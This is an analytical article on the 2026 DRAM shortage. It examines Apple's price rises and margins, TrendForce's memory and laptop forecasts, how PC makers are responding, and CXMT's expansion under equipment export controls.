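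Apple's laptop price increases fall within the 15–20% range of Dell's PC price increases at the end of 2025. Apple's inventory and buying power seem to have delayed its increases by about six months. The iPad Air's price rose further. It had cost the same as the MacBook Neo and now costs $50 more, so Apple did not raise every price by the same percentage. It may have kept the increase smaller on the Neo, its cheapest laptop, to compete with low-priced PCs.

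On the July call, Cook attributed the increases to a "100-year flood" on memory pricing. The comparison suggests a rare event that will pass, whereas Michael Dell called the shortage structural six weeks later. Cook also said that more suppliers would help with supply "and perhaps the pricing side". His caution about prices was sensible, because a new supplier would lower them only if it added enough output to ease the shortage.

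### What dearer memory does to the iPhone

Apple left the iPhone out of the June increases. The iPhone matters far more to the company than the Mac or the iPad because it brings in about half of revenue. In an October headline, 박 reported that iPhone prices were going up after those of the MacBook and iPad, but the article gives no amounts. The iPhone Duo starts at $1,999 in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *TIME Puts Apple CEO John Ternus on Cover, Lists iPhone Duo* (2026), but it is a new kind of product with no earlier price to compare it to.

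Before the September launch, the research firm TechInsights estimated that Apple would need to raise the iPhone 18 Pro's starting price by about $270, to about $1,371, to keep its gross margin the same, according to 虎嗅网. Only part of that $270 would go to memory makers. If the phone earns a gross margin of 48%, the figure for Apple as a whole in the quarter to June, it costs $573 to make at the old price of about $1,101. At $1,371, the same margin implies a cost of $713, so memory would add $140 to the cost of each phone.

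| Apple's choice | Price | Cost | Gross profit per phone | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise in memory costs | $1,101 | $573 | $528 | 48% |
| Keep the old price | $1,101 | $713 | $388 | 35% |
| Add only the extra cost | $1,241 | $713 | $528 | 43% |
| Keep the old margin | $1,371 | $713 | $658 | 48% |

In the third case, Apple makes the same dollar profit on each phone as before, but its margin falls by more than five percentage points. Investors watch the margin closely, so they could see this as a sign that the business is getting worse. In the last case, Apple earns more on each phone, as Dell does on its servers, but customers pay nearly twice the extra cost of the memory. The 48% margin is a company-wide figure that includes services such as iCloud storage, so the iPhone's own margin may differ.

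The *Financial Times* published a more alarming estimate in April. According to Milan's summary, memory could rise from about 10% of what Apple spends on iPhone materials, its share until recently, to 45% in 2027. 虎嗅网 gives the same percentages but expects memory to reach 45% by the end of 2026.

For memory to rise from 10% to 45% of the cost of materials, it would have to cost more than seven times as much, assuming the other parts stayed at the same price. In a phone with $100 of materials, memory would go from $10 to about $74, and the total would rise 64%. The fourfold increase that iClarified reported in June would bring memory's share to only 31%.

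The two estimates are also hard to reconcile. If the whole $573 cost of the phone above is treated as materials, memory would start at $57. The extra $140 implied by TechInsights would raise that to $197, or 28% of the new total. For memory to reach 45%, its cost would have to rise by about $365, and Apple would have to charge roughly $700 more for the phone to keep its margin. TechInsights estimated the cost of a phone about to go on sale, while the *Financial Times* looked a year ahead, so further price rises in 2027 could explain some of the difference. Still, 45% is best read as an upper figure that depends on memory prices rising well above their June 2026 level.

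### Apple's results in July and the autumn

Apple's profits have held up better than its executives' language might suggest. Revenue rose 16% to $109.4 billion in the three months to the end of June, Oreskovic reported. Earnings were $2.02 a share, including about 11 cents from a refund of import tariffs, while analysts had expected $1.89. Gross margin was 48%, excluding the refund.

Services help to explain why memory prices had not hurt Apple more. They brought in $30 billion, more than a quarter of revenue, and selling a subscription does not require Apple to put memory chips in another device. If more expensive memory cut the margin on everything else by five percentage points, Apple's overall margin would fall by about 3.6 points. That would still be a large loss, since each point was worth about $1.1 billion in the June quarter.

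Apple's forecast for the following quarter was weaker. It expected revenue to grow by 9–10%, below the 12% analysts had hoped for, and warned of pressure on its gross margin. It expected iPhone sales growth to slow from 22% to the mid-teens. Since the iPhone is about half of the business, this implied growth of only about 4–5% for the other half, more than half of which is services. If services grew by 8%, sales of Macs, iPads and everything else would barely grow, even though Apple had just raised many of their prices. The shares fell by about 6% that evening. However, processor supply was a large part of the problem, so the weak forecast does not measure what memory alone was costing Apple.

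Ternus presented the next results around the end of October. He said the memory pricing Apple was seeing was "unprecedented" and warned that costs would rise further in the last quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Apple's CEO John Ternus warns RAM cost increases are now 'unprecedented'*. The article attributes the results to Apple's third fiscal quarter, which must be a mistake. Gordon (2026) notes in *John Ternus, Apple’s new CEO, inherits a rebounding China business* that Apple's 2025 fiscal year ended on 27 September. The third quarter therefore ran from April to June, and Cook had already reported it in July. Ternus was presenting the fourth quarter, July to September. The further rise he expected falls in Apple's first fiscal quarter of 2027, which includes the Christmas season and the first sales of the Duo.

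The results beat analysts' expectations, with strong sales of the iPhone and Mac mini and in China, TechRadar reported. Apple's sales therefore held up despite the higher prices, at least in the first full quarter after June. This is consistent with what Ternus said about costs, because a company can sell more than expected and still earn less on each device, and stock bought earlier can hide part of the cost increase for a while.

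### The choices left to Apple

Ternus told analysts several times on the autumn call that Apple had only a few ways to limit the effect on consumers, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's earnings was all about unprecedented memory costs* (2026). It can accept a lower margin, charge more, put less memory into its devices, or find another supplier.

Apple was reported in April to be lowering the specifications of some iPhone 18 models to save money, as Milan noted. But cutting memory would be awkward because Apple's AI plans depend on it. In July, Cook called the ability to run some AI requests on the device "a competitive weapon", and it appeals to customers who do not want to send their data to a server. Apple (2026) advertises a camera feature on the iPhone Duo that runs AI models on the phone's processor to take a picture when people are posing. A model with 3 billion weights at one byte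 each would take up 3 gigabytes, a quarter of the memory in a 12-gigabyte phone. Apple could send more requests to data centres instead, but those centres also need memory.

A new supplier would avoid that problem, which helps explain why Cook and Ternus publicly kept the option open. 김 reports that Apple is already trying out chips from CXMT.

### Why weaker rivals may suffer more

The shortage may help Apple against some of its competitors. Nabila Popal, an analyst at IDC, told Gordon in April that Apple could outspend rivals for scarce chips, "a luxury many other Chinese players do not have". Apple was the second-largest seller of smartphones in China in the first quarter, with 19% of the market, up from fourth place a year earlier. Popal mainly credited the iPhone 17, including its new orange colour, so memory was at most a secondary reason. She was also speaking two months before Apple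 raised its prices. But Apple's autumn results were again strong in China, which is consistent with local rivals having a harder time.

Demand for Apple's most expensive phone, the Duo, also seems strong. It was due to go on sale in more than 70 countries and regions on 23 October, and on 20 October Kitson reported that very high demand had pushed deliveries into 2027, presumably for new orders. Long waits are weaker evidence of demand than sales figures, because a parts shortage can also cause them.

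Apple's high margin lets it absorb cost increases that makers of cheap devices can't. In the iPhone example above, Apple could absorb the whole $140 and still make $388 on each phone. A company that sells a $300 phone at a gross margin of 15% makes only $45 on it, so a $50 rise in memory costs would turn that profit into a loss. To recover the $50, it would have to raise its price by 17%, and its customers probably chose the phone because it was cheap. Makers of low-priced laptops have the same problem, and few can make up the difference by selling services.

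## TrendForce's forecast for PC memory in 2027

In October 2026 TrendForce forecast that 2027 would be another difficult year for makers of ordinary PCs. These companies have thinner margins than Apple, so they are less able to absorb higher costs.

On 8 October, TrendForce predicted in *Rising Costs Threaten Notebook Demand in 2027* (2026) that global laptop shipments would fall by a low-single-digit percentage and that high costs would become a bigger problem than parts shortages. The fall could reach high single digits if DRAM and processor prices stayed high and brands passed on more of the cost, according to Evertiq's *Rising component costs could push notebook shipments lower in 2027* (2026). TrendForce also thought that growth in PC DRAM supply might remain limited because AI servers would keep taking up the makers' most advanced capacity.

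A bleaker version of the forecast appeared two weeks later in 华商网's *2027年PC内存更难买也更贵* (2026), a Chinese news report of 22 October. According to the report, TrendForce thinks the supply of PC memory may shrink further in 2027 as makers move capacity to HBM and other data-centre products. The article gives no percentage for the fall and no figure for PC memory demand, and the severity of the shortage depends on both. For example, if people bought 3% fewer laptops with the same memory in each, the shortage would ease if supply stayed flat but worsen if supply fell by 10%.

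At an event in Seoul on 18 November, TrendForce forecast that the average price of general-purpose DRAM would rise by 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, then by 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5% in the four quarters of 2027 (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Compounded, the 2027 increases would leave prices 8–31% higher at the end of that year than at the end of 2026. TrendForce expects contract prices to fall in 2028 (Pritchard, *RAM Prices in 2027*, 2026). *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasted this with the makers' predictions. But TrendForce was forecasting prices, which can level off while chips are still scarce if buyers cannot afford to pay more.

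Other firms are somewhat more hopeful about 2027. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of the year, EconoTimes reported. Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly as DRAM capacity grows (Chiang, 2026).

### How TrendForce makes its forecasts

TrendForce estimates supply from the number of wafers each maker processes, the technology it uses and its output, all of which the firm covers in the datasheets listed in TrendForce's *Research Reports*. A forecaster can estimate demand by multiplying expected shipments of PCs, phones and servers by the memory in each, then allowing for changes in stocks. TrendForce tracks the stocks of suppliers and of each main group of customers, as TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) shows. It compares the two totals in a sufficiency ratio:

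sufficiency ratio = (supply − demand) ÷ demand

In July 2026 TrendForce put the ratio for all DRAM at about −1% to −2% for the year, according to DRAMeXchange's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026). At that ratio, makers would supply about 98 or 99 gigabytes for every 100 that customers wanted.

TrendForce expected the gap between memory supply and demand to widen in 2027. Several makers plan to open new capacity that year, but they must first install equipment and obtain materials, so production will not increase meaningfully until the second half, and most of the extra chips will arrive in 2028. TrendForce expected server shipments to grow faster than 2026's 17%, with more memory in each server. In August, TrendForce (2026) also reported that it expected HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50–60% and still fall short of demand.

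The ratio reflects a small difference between two large estimates, so the shortage would vanish from TrendForce's figures if it had overestimated demand by only 2%. In March, *Forecast* (Pant, 2026), from the research firm Gartner, had put the 2026 shortfall at 6.3%, at least three times TrendForce's later estimate. Demand is also hard to define in a shortage, because nervous customers order more than they need while others give up because of the price. Gartner expected high prices to eliminate 7% of the memory demand from phones and PCs.

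A ratio does not translate directly into a price either. Contract prices nearly doubled in one quarter when the shortfall was one or two per cent, because cloud companies would pay almost anything to avoid leaving a data centre unfinished. To forecast prices, analysts also have to judge how negotiations are going, and much of what they know comes from buyers and sellers with an interest in the outcome.

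TrendForce names cloud companies' spending as the main uncertainty, and its own forecasts are hard to reconcile. In August it expected the large cloud companies to raise their capital spending by 50% in 2027 and memory's share of that spending to rise from 47% to 68%, according to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026). For every $100 they spend in 2026, $47 goes to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 for memory and $48 for other costs such as processors, buildings and power equipment. They would have to install over 17% more servers with 9% less money for everything except memory. Either they will spend more than TrendForce expects, or memory will take a smaller share, or they will install fewer servers. In the last two cases, PC buyers might find memory easier to get.

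### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

TrendForce correctly predicted the direction of the market in 2026. Its *2026 Memory Price Forecast* (2025), last revised on 3 October 2025, projected widespread price increases despite weak consumer demand, because makers were moving capacity to more profitable server products.

But TrendForce badly underestimated how far prices would rise. By the end of that October it had raised its forecast for the fourth-quarter increase in conventional DRAM contract prices from 8–13% to 18–23%. On 2 February 2026 it raised its first-quarter forecast from 55–60% to 90–95%, according to TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026). The new forecast was probably close to the actual increase, since DRAM makers' total revenue rose by 81% that quarter even though most HBM was selling at prices fixed for the year.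 In May TrendForce raised its estimate of the whole 2026 memory market from $551.6 billion to $889.3 billion, EMSNow reported.

Its laptop forecasts changed just as much.

| When TrendForce made the forecast | Laptops in 2026, compared with 2025 |
|---|---|
| Before the first cut in late 2025 | +1.7% |
| Late 2025 | −2.4% |
| December 2025 | −5.4% |
| January 2026 | −9.4% |
| March 2026 | −14.8% |
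| June 2026 | −13% |

The first two rows refer to production and the others to shipments. The early figures come from EMSNow's *Rising Memory Prices Weigh on Consumer Markets* and Circuits Assembly, and the June figure comes from Kao (2026), *Notebook shipments expected to decline 13%*. In December TrendForce also published a worse case, a 10.1% decline, which assumed that memory prices would keep rising into the second quarter and that brands could not pass on the cost. Three months later, its main forecast was for a larger decline than that.

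Part of the reason is that the two forecasts are linked. TrendForce underestimated memory prices, so it expected people to buy more laptops. IDC's device forecasts also became outdated. Its *Global Memory Shortage Crisis*, published in December 2025, kept the official forecasts from November while acknowledging that the shortage had become more acute since then.

TrendForce seems to have lowered its most recent price forecast, although its record might suggest that its 2027 forecast is also too low. 华商网 reported in October that TrendForce had earlier predicted a rise of 15–20% by the end of the year, compared with the 10–15% it gave in Seoul, but the two figures may not refer to the same kind of memory. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, also found in late October that price growth had slowed sharply.

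### Contract, spot and retail prices

The index below roughly tracks contract prices for conventional DRAM. It uses the midpoint of each range estimated by TrendForce and sets the third quarter of 2025 at 100.

| Quarter | Rise on the previous quarter | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 18–23% | 121 |
| Q1 2026 | 90–95% | 232 |
| Q2 2026 | 53–58% | 361 |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | 417 |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | 469 |

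The second-quarter figure covers only server DRAM and comes from TrendForce's *Global Hi-Tech Industry Research Report*. The third-quarter figure is a July forecast from DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). PC memory prices rose faster than the table first suggests. TrendForce expected PC DRAM contract prices to rise 25–30% in the last quarter of 2025 (*DRAM Contract Price Oct. 2025*, 2025) and then at least double in the first quarter of 2026 (EMSNow, *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded*).

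More than half of the increase came in the first half of 2026, so a PC maker's average costs will keep rising even if prices level off. At the midpoints of TrendForce's November forecast, the average price for 2027 would be about 45% higher than the 2026 average.

Spot prices moved earlier and were already surging in October 2025, when traders held back stock hoping to sell it for more, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025). TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Feb. 2026* (2026) reports that by late February the spot market had paused while contract prices were still climbing. DDR5 spot prices strengthened again in the spring, but the spot market stayed within a narrow range in September.

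Retail prices were still rising at the end of November. A 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit, a pair of modules that a PC owner can install, cost about $675 on average in the United States, according to Pritchard. Retail prices tend to lag contract prices because module makers and shops first sell the stock they already have.

Contract prices rose by less than a figure published alongside reports of Michael Dell's warning. IT之家 wrote on 21 October that memory prices had risen by nearly 500% in twelve months, to almost six times their earlier level, but did not name the product, the type of price or the exact dates. In the fourth quarter of 2026, contract prices were 3.6 to 4.2 times their level of a year earlier, a rise of roughly 260–320%. They were 4.3 to 5.1 times their level in the third quarter of 2025, but that comparison covers fifteen months.

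The claim is more believable for retail prices. If the $675 kit had risen sixfold, it would have cost about $113 before the shortage reached shops, which is plausible. IT之家 was writing about people who build their own PCs, so it probably meant the price of such kits. The writer may also have confused a price that is 500% of the old one with a rise of 500%. Either way, the figure is not good evidence of what Dell, Lenovo or a cloud company pays.

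### Why PC buyers come last

Memory makers want to earn as much as they can from each wafer. In the second quarter of 2026, HBM sold for nearly the same price per bit as conventional DRAM, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026). Since HBM needs about three times as many wafers to produce the same number of bits, each HBM wafer brought in only about a third as much.

Accelerator companies therefore have to pay more to keep those wafers in 2027. EconoTimes reported that TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. The wafer area needed for one gigabyte of HBM4 could make three to four gigabytes of DDR5, so a PC maker would have to pay roughly $6 to $15 per gigabyte of DDR5 to match the revenue from HBM4.

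Many PC makers do pay about that much, and the gap between PC and server contract prices had narrowed by February 2026, so price alone does not explain why PC makers come last. Cloud companies also order far more memory and can commit to buying it for years, while PC makers worry about whether their customers will accept another price rise. In November 2025, memory makers were already supplying server customers first and giving PC companies the same amount as before or less, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Nov. 2025* (2025). By July 2026, PC and phone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford.

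Long-term supply agreements make the order of priority harder to change. Samsung said in July that it was moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). Within days, Han (2026) reported in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* that makers had already completed much of their negotiations over 2027 capacity. Large PC companies have also used such agreements to reserve more than 70% of Samsung's PC memory, according to 华商网.

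Small buyers have to compete for the memory that makers haven't promised to large PC companies. Suppose a maker produces 100 units of PC memory and has promised 70 to large companies, which leaves 30 for everyone else. If it then moves 20 units' worth of wafers to server memory, the large companies still get their 70 and only 10 are left. Cutting PC memory output by a fifth has reduced the supply to small buyers by two-thirds.

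This arithmetic helps explain some alarming predictions about supply. The chief executive of Apacer, a Taiwanese company that buys DRAM chips and assembles them into modules, said that supply to module makers could fall by more than 70% in 2027 (Uko, 2026, *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%*). Han's October report mentions a fall of 30–50% in supply from the leading makers over the next two to three quarters. That probably refers to what is left for buyers without long-term agreements. It cannot refer to the makers' total output, which is growing. Micron said that overall memory supply had risen by 25%, 华商网 reported.

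Apacer has a financial interest in its warning. It had built up $383 million of memory and raised another $124 million to secure more, so it would profit from higher prices. But those are also large sums for a small company to risk if it did not believe the warning. Small PC assemblers and people who build their own machines buy from companies like Apacer, so they are likely to feel any cut in supply first.

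### What the shortage adds to the price of a laptop

In March 2026 TrendForce estimated how rising memory and processor prices would affect a mainstream laptop that had sold for $900 a year earlier. DRAM and the solid-state drive normally make up about 15% of the cost of its parts. According to I-Connect007's *Rising Memory and CPU Prices Could Push Mainstream Notebook Prices Up*, TrendForce expected that share to exceed 30% in the first quarter of 2026 and calculated that the retail price would have to rise by more than 30% to preserve everyone's profit margins. The two estimates are consistent if memory and storage reached about 35% of the cost of parts. TrendForce's *Rising Memory and CPU Prices Could Push Mainstream Notebook Prices Up* (2026) reports that more expensive processors could bring the total increase close to 40%.

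A simplified example shows the effect of DRAM alone. If a $900 laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has $600 worth of parts, and DRAM and storage each account for half of the 15%, the DRAM costs $45. By the fourth quarter of 2026, at 4.7 times the old contract price, it costs about $210.

| | Before the shortage, 16 GB | Late 2026, 16 GB | Late 2026, 8 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | $45 | $210 | $105 |
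| Other parts | $555 | $555 | $555 |
| All parts | $600 | $765 | $660 |
| Retail price if only the extra cost is added | $900 | $1,065 | $960 |
| Retail price if profit margins stay the same | $900 | about $1,150 | $990 |

The buyer pays $165 to $250 more for the same laptop, before any increase in the cost of the drive or processor. Halving the memory removes most of the increase but makes the computer worse. Someone building a PC would have paid nearly $340 for 16 gigabytes at late November retail prices, about 60% more than the laptop maker pays in this example.

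### How PC makers have responded

TrendForce's Boyce Fan told Kao that by June the major laptop brands were raising their prices, focusing more on mid-range and expensive models, and lowering the specifications of their cheapest ones. Lenovo, the world's largest laptop maker, has an advantage because of its size. In December 2025 TrendForce (2025) thought that Lenovo might have to raise its list prices, but that its buying power could limit the increases and help it take market share from rivals. Dell and Apple, which raised some of their computer prices by 15–20%, have similar advantages.

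Brands also bought parts early. According to TrendForce (2026), this cheaper inventory was still holding down retail prices and protecting margins in September, but future models would reflect current costs more fully. TrendForce also found that month that PC and phone brands were cutting production and looking for other sources of memory.

According to Evertiq, TrendForce wrote in its October press release that 2026 shipments had benefited from brands stocking up and people replacing their laptops early, which it did not regard as a real recovery. Some of the people who bought early will not need a new laptop in 2027.

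In December, TrendForce forecast that laptop shipments would fall 5.4% in 2026 to about 173 million, which implies that brands shipped about 183 million in 2025. The 13% drop it expected in June would bring 2026 shipments down to about 159 million. A further fall of 3% would mean roughly 154 million in 2027, and a fall of 8% about 146 million. Shipments could be higher if early buying lifted 2026 above the June forecast.

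Brands may try to save money elsewhere. By the third quarter of 2026, the processor, DRAM and solid-state drive made up about 68% of the cost of parts in a $900 laptop, which leaves less to cut from the screen, case and battery. TrendForce expects some companies to move production back to China, where suppliers are close and assembly is cheaper. It estimates that factories outside China made about 24% of the world's laptops in 2025 and will make 21% in 2026, and that their share could fall below 20% in 2027.

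## CXMT's expansion and how much memory it could add

PC and phone brands seeking new memory suppliers in 2026 had few options. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron took 89.7% of the world's DRAM revenue in the first quarter, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Reportedly Eyes Second Beijing 12-inch DRAM Fab* (2026). ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), from Hefei in eastern China, came fourth with 7.6%. In its 19 October report on Michael Dell's warning, TechRadar said CXMT could double its production by 2028, but it expected the extra memory to go mostly to Chinese customers and saw little benefit for the average consumer elsewhere.

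### Origins, owners and products

Zhu Yiming, a chip designer who had worked in Silicon Valley, started CXMT with Hefei's city government in 2016. The large makers held decades of DRAM patents, so CXMT licensed patents from the estate of Qimonda, a German maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and hired some of its engineers, according to the SemiAnalysis study *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026). Qimonda's most useful legacy was a design that sinks each memory cell's control wire into a trench, which cuts the cell's area by a quarter and reduces leakage. All three large makers now use the same basic design. CXMT has also recruited in South Korea, where prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to it.

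Hefei's investment funds funded about 80% of CXMT's first phase and kept funding the company through nearly a decade of losses. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025, when it still had accumulated losses of about RMB 36.7 billion (over $5 billion). State-backed funds together hold more than 30% of the company, and Alibaba, a large cloud customer, owns nearly 4%.

CXMT raised RMB 57.9 billion (about $8.6 billion) by selling shares on Shanghai's Star Market in July 2026, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). It had planned to raise RMB 29.5 billion, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). The company expected a net profit of RMB 131–132.5 billion (nearly $20 billion) for the first nine months of the year, Li reported in *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit* (2026).

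Phones were CXMT's main market until recently. In 2025, LPDDR, the memory used mainly in phones, brought in 66% of its revenue, and DDR, used in PCs and servers, brought in 32%, Yicai reported. In the second quarter of 2026, CXMT's server revenue passed its mobile revenue for the first time, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*.

CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue rose from under 1% in 2023 to 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 10% a year later, according to Counterpoint figures reported by Financial News (2026). The share fell to 9% in the third quarter of 2026, when CXMT had revenue of RMB 118.7 billion (about $17.7 billion) and a gross margin of 89.5%, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026).

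CXMT's output grew more slowly than those revenue shares suggest. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT already shipped 9% of the world's DRAM bits in 2025. Nearly everything it sells is conventional DRAM, whose price rose sharply while its rivals' HBM mostly sold at prices fixed for the year. In the first quarter of 2026, CXMT shipped 11% more bits than in the previous quarter and charged about 57% more per bit.

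### Where the October forecasts came from

The press figures for CXMT came from an X account called P Equity Research, which compiled them from Counterpoint and TrendForce. Wccftech wrote up the post, and TechRadar based its report on Wccftech's. TechRadar put CXMT's production at "around 320,000 units this year", but this is a monthly rate, so anyone who read it as an annual total would underestimate CXMT's production twelvefold.

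In July, Counterpoint Research forecast that CXMT would expand from 320,000 wafers per month to 420,000 by 2027, using new fabs in Shanghai, Beijing and Hefei. Counterpoint says the company itself aims to double its capacity by 2030 and triple it by 2035, so the press reports dated the doubling two years too early. They may have drawn on a Reuters report from the summer. According to TrendForce, Reuters put the capacity of CXMT's three existing fabs at about 300,000 wafers a month and wrote that new ones could take the total above 600,000. Reuters gave no date for that total, and CXMT was still discussing one of the new fabs with local authorities.

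The Korea Times' *Is CXMT real threat to memory dominance of Samsung, SK hynix?* (2026) says the company plans to add capacity for 100,000 wafers a month in Shanghai in 2027 and another 100,000 in 2028. Wang and colleagues expect somewhat smaller increases, with CXMT's total capacity rising from 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 420,000 a year later and 500,000 at the end of 2028. The end-2028 total would be 56% more than Counterpoint's figure for mid-2026.

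It is more plausible that CXMT will double its memory output than its wafer output, because each wafer should hold more memory as the company's technology improves. Counterpoint expects CXMT's share of the world's DRAM bits to rise from about 9% to 11% by 2028. If world output grows by 20% a year from 2026, CXMT would make about 76% more memory in 2028 than in 2026.

CXMT also has a far more ambitious goal of taking 30% of the DRAM market by 2030, Shilov reported in *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* (2026). Doubling its wafer capacity would not be enough, because 30% of the world's capacity at the end of 2028 would already be about 860,000 wafers a month, based on Wang and colleagues' figures.

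Still, CXMT has a reason to keep growing even if prices fall. Counterpoint regards a 15% share as the minimum for long-term survival in DRAM. Taiwan's DRAM makers fell below that share in 2008, could not pay for their next fabs, and shrank to about 3% of the market.

### Turning wafers into memory

A CXMT wafer yields less memory than a Samsung one, partly because CXMT's cells are larger. Most of CXMT's output in 2026 comes from a process called G4, which is comparable to the third generation of what the industry calls 10-nanometre-class DRAM. Its rivals' flagship process in 2025 was the fifth generation.

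More of CXMT's dies also fail. In 2024 about 52% of the dies made on its main process worked, compared with 90% at the three large makers, according to Counterpoint figures in an article reposted on Sino Defence Forum's *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. That year, the investment firm Bernstein put CXMT's bit density at 55% of its main competitors', according to Asia Business Daily's *This Time Memory Semiconductors?*. Together, the lower yield and density suggest that a CXMT wafer then produced about a third as much memory as a rival's.

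The gap has narrowed since. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have about 17% of the world's wafer capacity at the end of 2027 and to ship 12% of its bits that year, which implies that each CXMT wafer would hold about 70% as many bits as the world average. CXMT's sales suggest a slightly lower figure. Counterpoint estimated that the world's makers sold about $200 billion of DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, at an average of $1.90 per gigabit. That is 13 billion gigabytes, or about 2,100 for each of the 6.3 million wafers that, by Wang and colleagues' figures, the world's fabs could process in three months. If CXMT's prices matched other makers' or were up to 10% lower, its $17.7 billion of sales implies 1,200 to 1,350 gigabytes per wafer, or roughly 60–65% of the average.

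Both comparisons understate how far CXMT's conventional wafers lag behind its rivals' conventional wafers, because the world average includes HBM wafers, which hold much less memory. The world average is still the right basis for estimating total bit output, and 60–75% is a reasonable range.

The table below estimates what share of the world's memory in 2028 would come from CXMT's growth in capacity since 2026. It uses average capacity over each year, because a fab that opens in December adds almost nothing to that year's output. CXMT's average for 2026 is about 308,000 wafers a month, halfway between the 265,000 it had at the start of the year and the 350,000 that Wang and colleagues expect at the end. Based on their figures, world capacity in 2028 averages about 2.7 million wafers a month, adjusted in each row for CXMT's capacity.

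| What happens to CXMT | Its average wafers per month in 2028 | Added since 2026 | Added share of world wafers | Added share of world bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion stops at the end of 2026 | 350,000 | 42,000 | 1.6% | about 1% |
| Wang and colleagues' forecast | 460,000 | 152,000 | 5.7% | 3.4–4.3% |
| Shanghai grows as planned, other sites stay the same | 500,000 | 192,000 | 7.1% | 4.3–5.3% |
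| Capacity nearly doubles, as in the press reports | 600,000 | 292,000 | 10.4% | 6.2–7.8% |

The second row is the most likely of the four, so the new wafers would supply around 4% of the world's memory. Counterpoint's forecast of an 11% bit share gives nearly 5%, but that includes the extra memory CXMT would get by improving the process at its existing fabs.

Four per cent is modest. At 20% growth a year, the world's makers together add that much in about two and a half months. Forecasts of a shortage also already include it. Wang and colleagues counted CXMT's new wafers and still expected DRAM supply to fall short of demand by a low- to mid-teens percentage in 2027. The shortage would be milder than they predict only if CXMT expanded faster than they assume.

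### Controls on chipmaking equipment

A lack of money is unlikely to stop CXMT's expansion. Its gross profit in the third quarter was about $16 billion, and a leading-edge DRAM fab usually costs more than $10 billion, according to the Reuters report that TrendForce relayed. In September, CXMT announced another RMB 35 billion of investment in wafer testing and research, much of it from the surplus from its share sale, as Yicai reported in *CXMT to Invest USD5.2 Billion to Enhance R&D, Memory Wafer Testing Capabilities* (2026).

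Equipment is a greater difficulty. The United States began restricting exports of tools for advanced DRAM to China in 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the rest of the world's chipmaking equipment, introduced their own controls in 2023. Chinese companies cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing the finest circuit patterns. They have to use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength more than ten times as long. To print very fine lines with them, a chipmaker splits a pattern into several exposures and etching steps. Each one takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last.

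CXMT does not need EUV for its next process, G5. Wang and colleagues note that Micron made the equivalent generation without it, though they expect CXMT to have a slower start and lower yields. Beyond G5, CXMT is working on designs that depend less on fine printing, such as vertical transistors and stacked, bonded wafers. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research thinks the restrictions could push CXMT to overtake its rivals, who have a financial reason to keep using the equipment they own. But TrendForce treats three-dimensional DRAM as a long-term project for CXMT, so it will probably add little memory by 2028.

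A tighter ban on DUV machines would hurt CXMT sooner, because it needs them to equip new fabs even for its current process. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would restrict immersion machines, the most precise DUV type, and could stop the expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. In July, members of both parties asked the Commerce Department to put CXMT on its Entity List, which would require suppliers to get licences for many exports to the company, as Akhter noted in *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (2026).

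CXMT is preparing for this by testing Chinese-made tools, according to Li's *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26* (2026). Replacing foreign machines would protect it from further controls, but Digital Today warned that relying only on domestic equipment could slow improvement in its HBM yields. New fabs might then open on time but produce fewer working chips than their wafer capacity suggests.

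### Memory for Chinese accelerators

CXMT may also use many of its new wafers for HBM. In December 2024 the United States barred the three large makers from selling China HBM2E or anything more advanced. Wang and colleagues found that some Korean HBM still reaches Chinese companies through third countries, but Huawei and other Chinese accelerator designers cannot count on it and need a domestic supplier.

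MS Hwang, a research director at Counterpoint Research, said in July that CXMT aimed to produce HBM from the end of 2026 and had designed the Shanghai fab with AI memory in mind (*CXMT's blockbuster debut in Shanghai sets stage for next test*, 2026). Estimates of its HBM output differ widely. Digital Today reported a plan for 60,000 wafers a month, a fifth of CXMT's capacity, but added that the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes had called mass production in 2026 unlikely. Wang and colleagues expect about 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

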